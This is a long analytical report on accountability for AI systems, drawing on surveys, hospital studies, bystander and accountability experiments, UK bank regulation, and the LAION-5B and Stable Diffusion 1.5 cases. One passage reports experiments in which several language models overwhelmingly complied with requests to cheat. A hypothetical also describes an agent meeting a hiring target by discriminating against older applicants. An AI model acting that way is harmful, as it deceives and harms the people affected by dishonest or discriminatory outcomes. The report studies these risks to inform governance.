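Three other surveys covered errors, ultimate responsibility and purchasing. Insightful Accountant's *Avalara Survey* describes a June 2026 poll of 1,505 senior finance leaders in the US, the UK, India and Australia, all at companies that had deployed, piloted or evaluated AI agents in the past year. ISACA (2026), an association for IT audit and security professionals, polled people on who is ultimately responsible for AI. Schellman's *New Report* (2026), from a compliance audit firm, covers who decides which AI products to buy and adopt.

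| Survey | Subject of the question | One of the answers | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG, global | Accountability for decisions that use AI | A named top executive, 29% | 3% |
| Stanford HAI | Main responsibility for AI governance | Information security, 21% | 5% |
| Avalara, in Insightful Accountant | Accountability for a significant error by an AI agent | The executive who approved the investment, 16% | 23% |
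| ISACA | Ultimate responsibility for AI | The board or executives, 28% | 20% did not know |
| Schellman | Authority to buy and adopt AI | The chief information officer (CIO) or head of IT, 42% | Not reported |

These answers could all be true of one company. At the retailer in the hiring case, the CIO might have approved the purchase of the ranking tool, while the information security team writes the rules on using AI and the head of recruitment is responsible for whom the shops interview. If the tool then wrongly rejected 300 applicants, a finance director might not know which of the three was accountable. A responsibility chart would list these duties in separate rows, but a survey with one question about "AI" merges them.

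Answers also depend on the respondent's position. A security analyst may tick "don't know" when the board has named an owner but never told the analyst. For the analyst, that is nearly as bad as having no owner, since someone who spots a fault needs to know whom to call. But it means that ISACA's 20% partly reflects what staff know, while KPMG's 3% reflects what senior leaders believe.

Sponsors also choose how to add up the answers. Avalara, which sells AI agents for tax work, announced that 76% of the finance leaders lacked dedicated in-house expertise to understand how their agents work. Journal of Accountancy's *Are finance leaders moving too fast on agentic AI?* reported from the same survey that 36% had no one specifically responsible for understanding them. Avalara's footnotes explain the gap:

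| Answer | Share | In Avalara's 76%? | In the 36%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one is currently responsible | 16% | Yes | Yes |
| The company is trying to hire or develop someone | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| The company relies on its IT team | 20% | Yes | No |
| The company relies on the vendor | 20% | Yes | No |

16% and 36% are both defensible estimates of the share of companies that have left the task unassigned. The 76% figure is a poor guide because it includes companies that gave the job to their own IT team. Avalara has an interest in the larger number, since it sells to companies that worry about controlling their agents. KPMG and McKinsey advise companies on AI governance, and Schellman audits it, so they also gain if readers conclude that ownership needs work. These interests don't make the underlying answers false, but the breakdown is more useful than the headline figure.

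### Whom managers expect to take the blame

Gerut (2026) reported in *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree* on a survey of 108 executives and board members by the consultancy Pearl Meyer. Ninety per cent of the board members said that leading AI effectively was a job for the top executives and the people who report to them, but the executives disagreed. In August, Gerut (2026) reported in *Companies are spending trillions on AI* on another Pearl Meyer survey, in which 53% of board members, but only 34% of top executives, found it consistently clear which executive or team makes decisions about AI.

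The most likely explanation is that directors hear from whichever executive presents the AI strategy, while the executives know about the arguments beforehand. Alternatively, the directors may have come from different, better organised companies than the executives. Interviewing both groups at the same firms would show which explanation is right.

CIOs have reason to expect blame for AI outcomes. ABA Journal's *Company execs who don’t deliver on AI may face job risks* describes a global survey in which nearly a third of CIOs had been asked to justify AI outcomes they could not fully explain. These CIOs are close to Elish's moral crumple zone, although they usually have more power over purchases than front-line workers do. CIO Dive relays advice that CIOs settle who is accountable before something goes wrong, by forming a committee with legal, compliance and the business units that use the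 AI.

Half of the 640 chief executives in a BCG survey of nearly 2,400 executives thought their job was at risk if AI did not pay off. That gives them a strong reason to focus on returns, but it may give them little reason to care about people affected by an AI tool, such as rejected applicants, and it could push them to release the tool sooner.

*Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports on a Wharton study in which managers found it unclear who should be held responsible as companies give AI more autonomy. This is a separate question from who will be held responsible. A manager might think the vendor should pay for a faulty ranking of job candidates but still expect the head of recruitment to lose her job over it.

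Almost all these respondents were senior, so the surveys provide little evidence about whom recruiters or junior engineers expect to be blamed. A poor assignment of responsibility is most likely to hurt these workers.

### Do organisations with an owner do better?

McKinsey scores organisations from 1 to 4 on how developed their responsible AI practices are. Those with clear ownership, particularly in AI-specific governance roles or internal audit and ethics teams, averaged 2.6. Those without a clearly accountable function averaged 1.8. The comparison is partly circular because governance is one of the five areas that make up the score, so an organisation with nobody in charge would score lower for that reason alone.

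KPMG reports that 14% of organisations with clear accountability had reached "established" returns on their AI spending, compared with 4% of the others. But the chart behind this claim compares organisations where the chief executive is accountable with those where the chief executive is less accountable or not accountable. A company that had put a chief AI officer clearly in charge could fall into the second group. So the difference may have more to do with whether the chief executive is accountable than with whether accountability is clear. Higher returns could also lead to chief executive accountability, since a chief executive will more readily take responsibility for a project that is already making money.

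Neither comparison measures harm to people outside the company, though Stanford HAI's incident figures come a little closer. The share of organisations reporting an AI incident stayed at 8% between 2024 and 2025, although more organisations had given a function the main responsibility. Among affected organisations, the share that rated their own response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%. These figures are weak evidence against naming owners, because only about 40 of some 500 organisations reported an incident, and staff with a clear duty to look for incidents may judge their response more harshly. But the figures also don't show that having more owners had yet led to fewer incidents.

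### Who tests the models in hospitals

Researchers can avoid the vagueness of "ownership" by asking whether anybody did one particular task. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, *Health Affairs*, 2025) takes this approach, using answers from 2,425 hospitals to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey on information technology. About 65% of the hospitals used AI or other predictive models, for example to estimate which patients would get worse. Most of those hospitals got models from the company that supplied their electronic health records.

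Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias on such data. Local testing matters because a model can do well on the patients its maker chose and badly on a hospital's own, as happened with a widely used model for detecting sepsis. The supplier can't easily run this test without the hospital's data. If the hospital assumes that the supplier has run it, no one takes responsibility for it, as with the handover between the vendor and the retailer in the hiring case.

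Hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they built their own, belonged to a larger health system or had high operating margins. This suggests that local testing depends on money and expertise. A small hospital could name an owner for monitoring, but that person might have no statistician to help them.

The hospitals reported on themselves, so the figures may be too favorable. Testing before launch also differs from monitoring, which has to continue as patients and treatments change. The data are from 2023, before many hospitals had adopted newer generative tools. Even so, this is better evidence about monitoring than any of the corporate polls, because hospitals were asked whether they had tested the tool on their own patients, which is harder to answer by pointing to someone's job title.

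### Developers who place responsibility elsewhere

Surveys rarely reach the engineers who build the components of AI systems. Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, open-source projects and universities for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*. Many did not think it was their job to answer the questions in responsible AI guidelines. Some thought they lacked the power or the skill, and others thought the work belonged to the person before or after them in the supply chain.

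Widder and Nafus attribute this mainly to how people build software. Engineers make modules that others can reuse without knowing what is inside, and the maker of a good module need not know how people will use it. Thinking about harm then seems like someone else's job. Pressure to reach many users, concern for reputation and a focus on customer requests also affect which kinds of ethical work get done. Some of the remaining ethical work falls to low-status staff.

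In the hiring case, an engineer at the lab might say that she cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. An engineer at the vendor might say that any bias in the language model came from the lab. Each has a point. It would be unfair to hold the lab's engineer responsible for how a retailer treats shop applicants, which she can neither see nor control. But she knows that the lab never tested the model on judging people, and she can make sure the vendor knows too.

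This is close to what Widder and Nafus recommend. They criticise checklists that assume an engineer can see and control the whole system, and want people to work out their obligations from their own position in the chain, including obligations to people elsewhere in it. The idea fits handovers well, but the company needs to write the obligation down, because an engineer who feels responsible for telling the vendor about missing tests may still not do it when a deadline comes.

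### Data work that few people value

Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) studied an earlier stage of the lifecycle in *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*. They interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States who worked on high-stakes systems in areas such as health and wildlife conservation. Ninety-two per cent had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with the data causes a series of worsening effects later on.

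These cascades tended to stay hidden for a long time, and many were avoidable. Sambasivan and colleagues blame conventional AI practice, which undervalues data quality. Employers and academic conferences reward people for better models, so collecting and labelling data carefully brings little credit. Poor documentation between organisations makes the problem worse, because the person who finds a fault may not be able to trace it to the person who could have prevented it.

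The 92% is not an estimate of how common cascades are in AI generally, because the researchers chose practitioners in demanding fields, who often had little usable data, and did the study before companies began to build most of their products on large general-purpose models. The explanation is more widely useful than the number. If nobody gets promoted for owning a dataset, the accountable role for data sourcing will tend to go to whoever is least able to refuse it.

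KPMG's survey offers some supporting evidence from senior leaders. Only 35% of them said it was "very clear" who was accountable for the quality of AI data and for refreshing it, although just 3% of the same group called accountability for AI-informed decisions unclear.

### Workers who have to defend the result

Employees at the end of the chain use AI and have to justify what it produces. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a 2026 interview study of 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management. The AI systems at their workplaces acted as "arbiters", and the workers had to explain and defend the decisions. SmarterArticles concludes that naming one human owner can shift blame from the companies that built and deployed the system to the nearest employee, who did not design it and could hardly stop it.

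Interviews with sixteen people cannot show how common this is, but they reveal a problem that the surveys would miss. A company that has assigned a nurse or loan officer to approve each AI recommendation can truthfully report a clear owner. But how much that approval means depends on how much time the reviewer has, whether they can see the reasons for a recommendation, and what happens to them if they often disagree with the AI.

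In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked their panel of AI experts whether governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail, and 72% agreed that it will. One panellist, the chief executive Amit Shah, called the phrase "autonomous decision maker" a "governance fiction" that helps people shift blame. He is right that an agent can't be held accountable, so a human must be. But his argument doesn't establish which human, and the easiest one to name is often the one with the least control.

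### Can the owners act?

The surveys and interviews agree more than their headlines suggest. Survey respondents are confident about general questions and much less confident about practical ones. As with data quality (35%), only about a third of the leaders KPMG surveyed gave the top rating to their rules on when humans should override AI outputs, or to how easily staff can pause AI-driven decisions. In ISACA's poll, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% thought they could do it within an hour. Schellman found that most enterprises have a sense of who owns AI risk, but few know what happens once the risk becomes an incident. In PwC (2025), half of the respondents named turning principles into repeatable processes as their biggest hurdle.

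If a company doesn't know how to halt an AI system, nobody there has usable authority to stop it, even if its organisation chart assigns that authority to someone. The surveys on the three lines model likewise record structures that exist on paper. Frimpong, who surveyed 351 organisations about formal responsibilities for AI, similarly criticises governance frameworks for assuming, without checking, that an organisation has the capacity to oversee AI.

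The surveys and interviews differ on the value of naming an owner. McKinsey and KPMG present clear ownership as a mark of better-run companies. In the interviews, the problems come from the conditions around the owner, such as rewards that favour models over data, or a supply chain that hides one company's choices from the next. Both could be right, since naming someone may help a company that already has the staff and contracts to support that person, but do little for one that doesn't. The surveys can't separate these cases because they rarely include questions about what the owner is able to do.

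A better study would question several people about one system, and *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) provides a method for this. It describes how outsiders can assess the way an organisation builds and runs an AI system. The assessors begin with a responsibility matrix, which sets out how involved each group is at each stage, from the first idea to monitoring. The groups include leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and the communities the system affects. The assessors then interview people in these groups about whether they carried out their responsibilities, and examine the data, models and test results. A scoring guide and a report template help them turn their findings into recommendations.

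Kim and colleagues tried the method on a tool that tags business documents at a large private firm and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing. They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early signs that the method is usable in different settings and finds problems specific to each system. The test was small, and the people who designed the method ran both pilots. They did not try to show that better processes cause better outcomes.

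The matrix records who should do the work, so an assessor could also ask who believes the work is theirs. At the hiring tool's vendor, the assessor might separately ask the product head, the model lead, the test lead and the support lead who can switch the tool off tonight, and then ask the person named to show how. If the four gave different names, the company would have a problem that its own survey answer would not show. Repeating this at a few dozen companies would cost far more than an online poll, but it would show how often the owner on paper can stop the system.

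## Experiments and bank rules on naming a person

Surveys can't easily separate the effect of having an owner from the effects of other things well-run companies do differently. Psychology experiments can isolate it better because researchers control how many people share a duty and whether anyone will have to justify a decision, but they usually involve students or online volunteers and small rewards. The closest high-stakes test comes from UK banks, which have had to assign their main activities to named executives since 2016.

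### Sharing a duty with unseen strangers

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, recruited 72 New York University students for what seemed to be a discussion over an intercom. Each student sat alone in a room and believed that one, two or five others were taking part. The other voices were recordings, including one of a person acting out a seizure, which cut off after about two minutes. The students could not find out whether anyone else was helping. The table covers the 52 women in the main comparison, and its last column gives the chance that at least one bystander acts, calculated with Darley and Latané's formula.

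| Other bystanders the student believed in | Students | Reported the seizure before the recording cut off | Average time to report | Chance that at least one bystander would have reported by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

Each student was much less likely to act if she thought others were listening. But the victim's overall chance of help by the end of the seizure was about the same, because if five people each have a 31% chance of acting, there is an 84% chance that at least one will. Groups were slower to help. After 45 seconds, a lone bystander had a roughly even chance of having acted, while a group of five had no chance. Delay also matters with a faulty ranking tool, because the retailer rejects more applicants each day the fault remains.

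The students' situation is more like a handover between two companies than a team in one office, where colleagues can just ask each other. The vendor's support lead cannot see whether the retailer has already looked into a complaint, so each can assume the other is dealing with it.

However, Darley and Latané did not put anyone in charge. The lone student acted quickly because there was nobody else, which is different from being assigned the job in a group of five. Naming one engineer out of five might make her act faster but make the other four less likely to speak up, and this experiment can't show which effect is larger.

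The students who failed to help were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands and seemed unable to decide. Those in the larger groups said that the other bystanders had not affected their behaviour, but the timings show that they had. This is a reason to be careful with any study that asks people whether a rule about responsibility has changed what they do.

The 31% is only four of the 13 students in the largest group size, so the exact figures are uncertain. Newspapers had also exaggerated the 1964 New York murder that prompted the research. But according to *Bystander Apathy*, an online psychology text, the critics who publicised those errors still found the experiments persuasive, and researchers have since written more than 1,000 articles and books on the effect.

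### When having to explain a decision improves it

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments in which people expected to justify their judgements to somebody. This expectation sometimes reduced bias, sometimes had no effect and sometimes made bias worse. People thought most carefully when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they did not know. It also helped if the audience was well informed, cared about accuracy, had a legitimate reason to ask and wanted to know how people had reached their decisions. People who already knew what the audience wanted tended to shift their judgements towards it, and those who had already committed themselves looked for ways to defend what they had done.

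These conditions are easy to break in a company. Suppose a week before launch, the hiring tool's vendor names its product head as accountable for the release, and the board has already told customers the date. She knows what the board wants and has spent a year on the tool, so having to justify the release will probably make her better at arguing for it. She would have more reason to look for faults if the vendor had appointed her before training began and made her explain the tests to a reviewer with no stake in the launch date.

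Tetlock told Beck in an interview for The Atlantic that accountability almost always influences decisions, but that only carefully designed forms improve them. He defined accountability as who must answer to whom, for what, and under what ground rules. Most of the experimental effects come from the audience a person answers to and the ground rules, both of which a responsibility chart leaves out.

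Working managers may respond differently from students. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could make them favour information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, and it did not always lead them to rely on the most accurate information.

Hall's (2015) review of accountability at work cites a 1989 study that linked accountability to more age stereotyping, and other studies that linked it to wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. A recruiter who answers to shop managers for the hiring tool's shortlists might give them the young applicants she thinks they want. If an auditor checked her decisions for age bias, she would have a reason to guard against it.

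### Giving the work to a machine

Having an AI agent carry out an act may change what an owner is willing to ask for. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this question. In the first study, 597 people saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could cheat by reporting higher numbers than they saw. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves.

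Other participants had a machine report for them. About 75% stayed honest when they had to specify which number to report for each roll, compared with about half when they chose the machine's training data and about 15% when they set a dial between accuracy and profit. A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, produced almost the same figures. Köbis and colleagues argue that people who write "report a six" for every roll have to see themselves as cheats, while people who turn a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine.

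When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked for more from a machine than from a human. About half of the human agents who were asked to cheat fully refused, even though they stood to gain by complying, while GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overwhelmingly complied. Newer models may refuse more often. An explicit ban on cheating in the particular task worked best, but someone has to think to write one for each task.

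A company that replaces junior staff with agents might therefore lose people who would have refused a bad instruction. Replacing them also makes vague instructions more dangerous. The vendor's product head might tell an agent to raise the share of shortlisted applicants whom retailers go on to hire, and the agent might do this by favouring younger people, though she never asked it to discriminate. If she had to sign off on the method, including which data the agent may use and which shortcuts it may not take, she would find it harder to avoid knowing about the discrimination.

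Other experiments are more reassuring. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, payoffs were about the same whether players knew they were dealing with a person or could not tell, although many players had let a language model decide for them. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegation can make people more cooperative. The paper also describes an older experiment in which people who gave money away through a human agent tended to pick agents who gave the least. So delegating to humans can cause some of the same problems, and the result depends on the task.

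None of these experiments made a person approve an AI's output and then answer for it, as a sign-off rule does. A direct test would give reviewers AI-written work containing planted errors and tell half of them that they would have to explain their approval to an expert. Comparing how many errors each half caught would show whether having to answer for an approval helps reviewers catch errors. The researchers could then raise the number of items per day to find the workload at which any difference disappears.

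### Named executives at UK banks

After the financial crisis, a UK parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. "A buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere," it wrote in 2013. This led to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since March 2016 and now covers insurers and most other financial firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run the regime. The PRA oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the FCA oversees how firms treat customers and markets.

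The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains that regulators must approve each senior manager before they start. Each manager has a statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map showing how these statements fit together. According to *Reforming Bank Culture* (Hickman, 2023), the regime lists 21 specific responsibilities, each of which should go to one person. The map resembles a responsibility chart, but a regulator can ask to see it and can punish the people on it.

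Senior managers must also take "reasonable steps" to control the business they are responsible for, including when they delegate. A manager does not break this duty just because something goes wrong. This partly answers Matthias's worry about blaming people for what they could not predict, because a regulator can ask whether the head of lending had a model tested.

The PRA has more specific expectations for models. Since May 2024, its model risk principles have applied to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The PRA expects these banks to keep an inventory of their models, have independent staff validate them, and identify a senior manager with overall responsibility for managing model risk. That manager is responsible for the whole framework, so the bank still has to assign each model to someone more junior. But this role is the closest existing equivalent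 to an accountable owner for AI, because it covers development, testing and use.

### What changed at the banks

For its 2020 evaluation, the PRA surveyed a sample of 140 firms. Of the senior managers who replied, 94% said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, as did 96% of the firms. The PRA itself advised caution about the results because it regulates the firms it surveyed. Reid adds in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the 120 firms that took part were less than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 the PRA regulates. The main problem is that executives were judging their own conduct, which a larger sample would not fix.

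Other, weaker evidence points the same way. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank employees whether their leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. These answers are more credible because staff were judging their bosses, but the survey covered a widening group of banks, which could explain some of the rise. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* describes a survey of 60 senior managers at 25 banks by the trade association UK Finance. The senior managers reported more caution, but there was less evidence of a change among other staff.

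Australia introduced a similar regime for banks in 2018. *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* draws on a survey and 41 interviews at 15 organisations there, and concludes that executives felt more accountable and managed risks more diligently as a result. One of the researchers, Canestrari-Soh, wrote in *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (2021) that the regime was working "for now". The interviewees included people who reported to the executives, which is an advantage over the PRA's survey, but the study still relies on what people said.

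Econometric studies of UK banks could measure behaviour directly, but they mostly concern pay. Sakalauskaite and Harris, in *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, used 2014–2019 data from six major banks and found that a cap on bonuses did not slow growth in total pay for the bankers it affected most. Yerramilli (2025) found no significant rise in credit risk or in the risk of extreme losses after the UK removed the cap. Neither study isolates the effect of naming a responsible person. The rules on naming a person took effect at all UK banks on the same day, so there are no untreated banks for comparison. Their later extension to insurers and other firms might allow a comparison, though insurers differ from banks in many other ways.

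Few people have been punished under the regime. The PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and late 2020, and most of the cases it had concluded concerned older rules. The Law Gazette reported that only one person had been sanctioned under the regime in its first four years. In about four and a half years, firms notified the PRA of disciplinary action against senior managers 16 times, across roughly 7,850 senior posts. These figures could mean that the threat of punishment deters misconduct or that regulators rarely carry it out, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality?* leans towards the second explanation.

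The regime may matter more in ordinary supervision. About 70% of PRA supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account, and in letters to banks they increasingly ask which senior manager will deal with a particular risk. Some firms told the PRA that handovers between senior staff had improved. This benefit is modest but plausible, because a new executive who must sign a statement of responsibilities has a reason to ask her predecessor what is unfinished.

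### Hiding problems and avoiding the post

Critics warned that personal exposure would drive good people away. As the regime started in 2016, Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* reported that some bankers were avoiding senior roles and playing down their importance. Six months later, Pinsent Masons' *Six months on, Senior Managers Regime has increased interest in individual accountability* (2016) described less interest in senior posts and more defensive behaviour. Industry research in AIMA's *Held to account* found that some future leaders would decide against such roles.

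These fears seem to have eased. The PRA reported in 2020 that the early nervousness had faded, and Hickman wrote that the regime did not appear to have deterred good candidates. The interview study *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025) still identifies recruitment as a concern, and found that the lack of enforcement mattered little except as a signal. Executives who decline a post rarely announce why, so surveys of people who accepted one will understate the problem.

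Defensive behaviour is better documented. Hickman (2024), writing about the same interviews, describes managers who took more care and kept fuller records, but also some who acted to protect themselves from blame. Careful work and self-protection are hard to tell apart. For example, a record that the product head refused the test lead's request for two more weeks protects the test lead and is also what an investigator needs. Record-keeping does harm if people spend their time on it and stop making decisions, or if they write down only what flatters them.

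There is less direct evidence on whether named managers conceal faults, but the regime's rules on references give them a motive to. A firm that hires a senior manager must ask previous employers for references covering six years, so an honest mistake could be reported to a manager's next employer. The PRA found that firms were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment, and asked whether some references were needlessly punitive.

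The duty to take reasonable steps, by contrast, encourages managers to report faults, since early reporting is one of the clearest steps they can take and hiding a fault is a breach. Whether managers report or hide faults probably depends on how regulators and employers treat the first few people who own up. An AI company could encourage its named owners to report problems by promising in writing that a prompt report will count in their favour, then publishing examples of this inside the company.

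### Who answers for AI at a bank?

The regulators have decided against creating a new senior post for AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, many firms are therefore looking to the chief operations officer, who is already responsible for technology. In 2020, the PRA likewise preferred to rely on existing posts for new risks wherever possible. This avoids having everyone send AI problems to one specialist with no power over the business. But a chief operations officer may know whether a lending model is running without knowing whether it treats borrowers fairly. A bank could split the duty in its statements of responsibilities, making the head of lending responsible for the decisions and the chief operations officer responsible for the system.

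In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the regulators' "wait-and-see" approach and, according to Ropes & Gray, asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much accountability it expects. That month, *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported lawyers' fears that gaps in the rules could leave senior managers answerable for AI failings. The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance followed in July and left the regime unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

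The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice, and governance and accountability is one of its three main subjects, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported that lawyers warned of enforcement after the FCA found failings at more than 200 firms. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complained that the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects.

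In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) summarises it as reminding firms that obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. That reminder leaves unclear what those managers must do. If an AI agent handles requests from customers who cannot pay, the bank's senior manager still has to guess whether testing the agent before launch counts as taking reasonable steps, or whether she must also have staff check a sample of its decisions every week.

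The government is meanwhile loosening the regime. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025) proposed to reduce its burden on firms, and by July 2026 a bill to remove the more prescriptive requirements had reached the House of Lords, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). The FCA has also proposed letting firms notify it of some appointments instead of seeking approval. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* consider this risky. If executives appointed without approval behave like those who were approved, naming someone and defining their duty may be enough on their own.

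### AI developers have no licence to lose

A bank and its most senior managers need permission to operate. An AI lab and its executives generally don't, and a lab's head of product could approve a harmful release and join a competitor the next month with no compulsory reference. The parts of the bank regime that depend on paperwork would be easy to apply to AI labs. A lab could write statements of responsibilities and a map of who is responsible for what, and an official could ask which executive will fix a particular risk. The evidence from banks does not show how well these measures would work without the threat of losing permission.

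Pay could supply some of that threat. Banks hold back part of their senior staff's bonuses for years and can cancel or reclaim them. Between 2014 and 2018 they reported nearly 400 risk events that led them to cut variable pay, though the PRA could not confirm that the regime had added to this. Labs could write similar terms into their contracts, but an executive whose shares gain value with every release would hesitate only if the deferred sum were large.

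Jobs also change less at banks than at AI labs. A head of lending does roughly the same work each year, whereas a lab may reorganise its teams or give half of somebody's tasks to an AI agent within months, so its map of who is responsible for what would go out of date faster. The harm from a bad loan also often returns to the bank as a loss, which gives its board a reason to care who approved it. The vendor of a hiring tool loses nothing when the tool rejects applicants, unless they complain.

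The regime could still influence labs through their customers. It covers people at financial firms, so if a bank builds its lending system on a lab's model, the bank's senior manager answers for choosing that model. She can ask the lab to name who approved the model and who will tell her when it changes.

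## Failures in data, training and updates

Case reports can show which task nobody was responsible for when something went wrong, a detail that surveys and experiments rarely capture. The best-documented cases from the early stages of the lifecycle involve datasets that people had copied before anyone acted on their faults, and chatbot updates that companies had to correct within days.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

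LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B for training and studying image generators. The dataset had about 5.85 billion entries, each pairing a caption with a link to an image on the public web. LAION did not store the images, so developers had to download them from the links.

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) that the training set included many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. His team mostly compared digital fingerprints of the images with those in child-protection organisations' databases, so nobody had to look at the pictures.

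LAION had given itself the task of filtering the data, and LAION (2023) replied that it had applied its own "rigorous filters" before publishing, but its tools were not good enough. According to 404 Media, public chats show that LAION's leaders already knew such images might end up in their data. Fortune (2023) reports that Google decided in 2022 not to release Imagen, an image generator it had built on a LAION dataset, after an audit found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in the data. That decision did not oblige LAION or anyone else to re-examine the data.

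Nobody seems to have had the job of warning LAION either. The Stanford team reported the image addresses to child-protection organisations in the United States and Canada. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from Bloomberg one day before the report came out, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, since people who find security flaws in software normally tell its maker before they publish. An earlier warning would have let LAION withdraw the dataset sooner, but it would not have removed the copies that people had already downloaded.

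LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023. Over the next few months it compared its entries with more than 16 million fingerprints from two child-protection organisations and with others from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. In August 2024 it published the result as Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. That bound covers only images that somebody had already identified, because the comparison could not detect others.

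LAION could only urge people with old copies to switch to the new version, or to delete from their copies whatever was missing from the new one. It could not tell who had followed this advice. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that open datasets are hard to clean or stop from spreading when no central authority hosts the data. Re-LAION-5B is a slight improvement because users must state their affiliation before downloading it, which gives LAION some idea of whom to warn next time.

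### Who answers for Stable Diffusion 1.5?

Several organisations contributed to the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of the university LMU Munich had developed the original model. The company Stability AI paid for the computing power, and the training data came from LAION. When Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face in 2022, Stability AI asked the site to remove it, calling the release a leak of its intellectual property. In *Legal issue(s)*, the Hugging Face employee julien-c flagged the model as having disputed rights and invited both companies to explain themselves in public. Runway's chief executive denied any breach and thanked Stability AI "for the compute donation". Stability AI then withdrew its request.

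The companies had settled who could publish the model. Who would look after it was still unclear two years later, when outside safety experts asked why it was still available. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports the answers:

| Organisation | Its part in the model | Its answer in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Runway | Created version 1.5 | None |
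| Stability AI | Paid for the computing power | It did not release or maintain version 1.5 |
| Hugging Face | Hosted Runway's copy | It does not tolerate abuse material. After the model disappeared, it said it had not removed it and suggested asking Runway |
| Civitai | Hosted another copy | It did not know what the training data was, and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse |

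People had downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than 6 million times in the previous month. Thiel had proposed in December 2023 that legitimate platforms stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion, as PBS reported at the time. Runway deleted the model's page eight months later. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the company called this a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained". By the company's own description, the most popular image generator on the site had no active maintainer.

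Copies of the model remained available after the page was deleted. A community group with one listed member keeps a copy on Hugging Face, which showed a download count of 2.36 million beside it in November 2025. Other copies were still online in the summer of 2026. One of them, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, carries a notice that it is not affiliated with Runway.

Responsibility for these copies is hard to place. Runway released the model under a licence that gives everyone an irrevocable right to copy and distribute it, so it cannot recall the copies. A safety commitment in Stability AI's *Stable Safety* covers versions "developed exclusively by Stability AI", which seems to exclude this one. The volunteers who uploaded copies can delete them, but nobody has made them responsible for what other people do with the model.

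The hosting sites have the most practical power. Thorn, a child-safety charity, argues in Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* that these sites and the model's builders can reduce the risk by removing such models. A site cannot study every upload, but it can recognise an exact copy of a file by its fingerprint, which is how Stanford's team found the images. Determined users would still find the model elsewhere, but removal would make it less convenient to get, which may matter for a model with millions of downloads. Removal would also inconvenience the many people who use the model lawfully, so someone at each site needs the authority to make and explain that decision.

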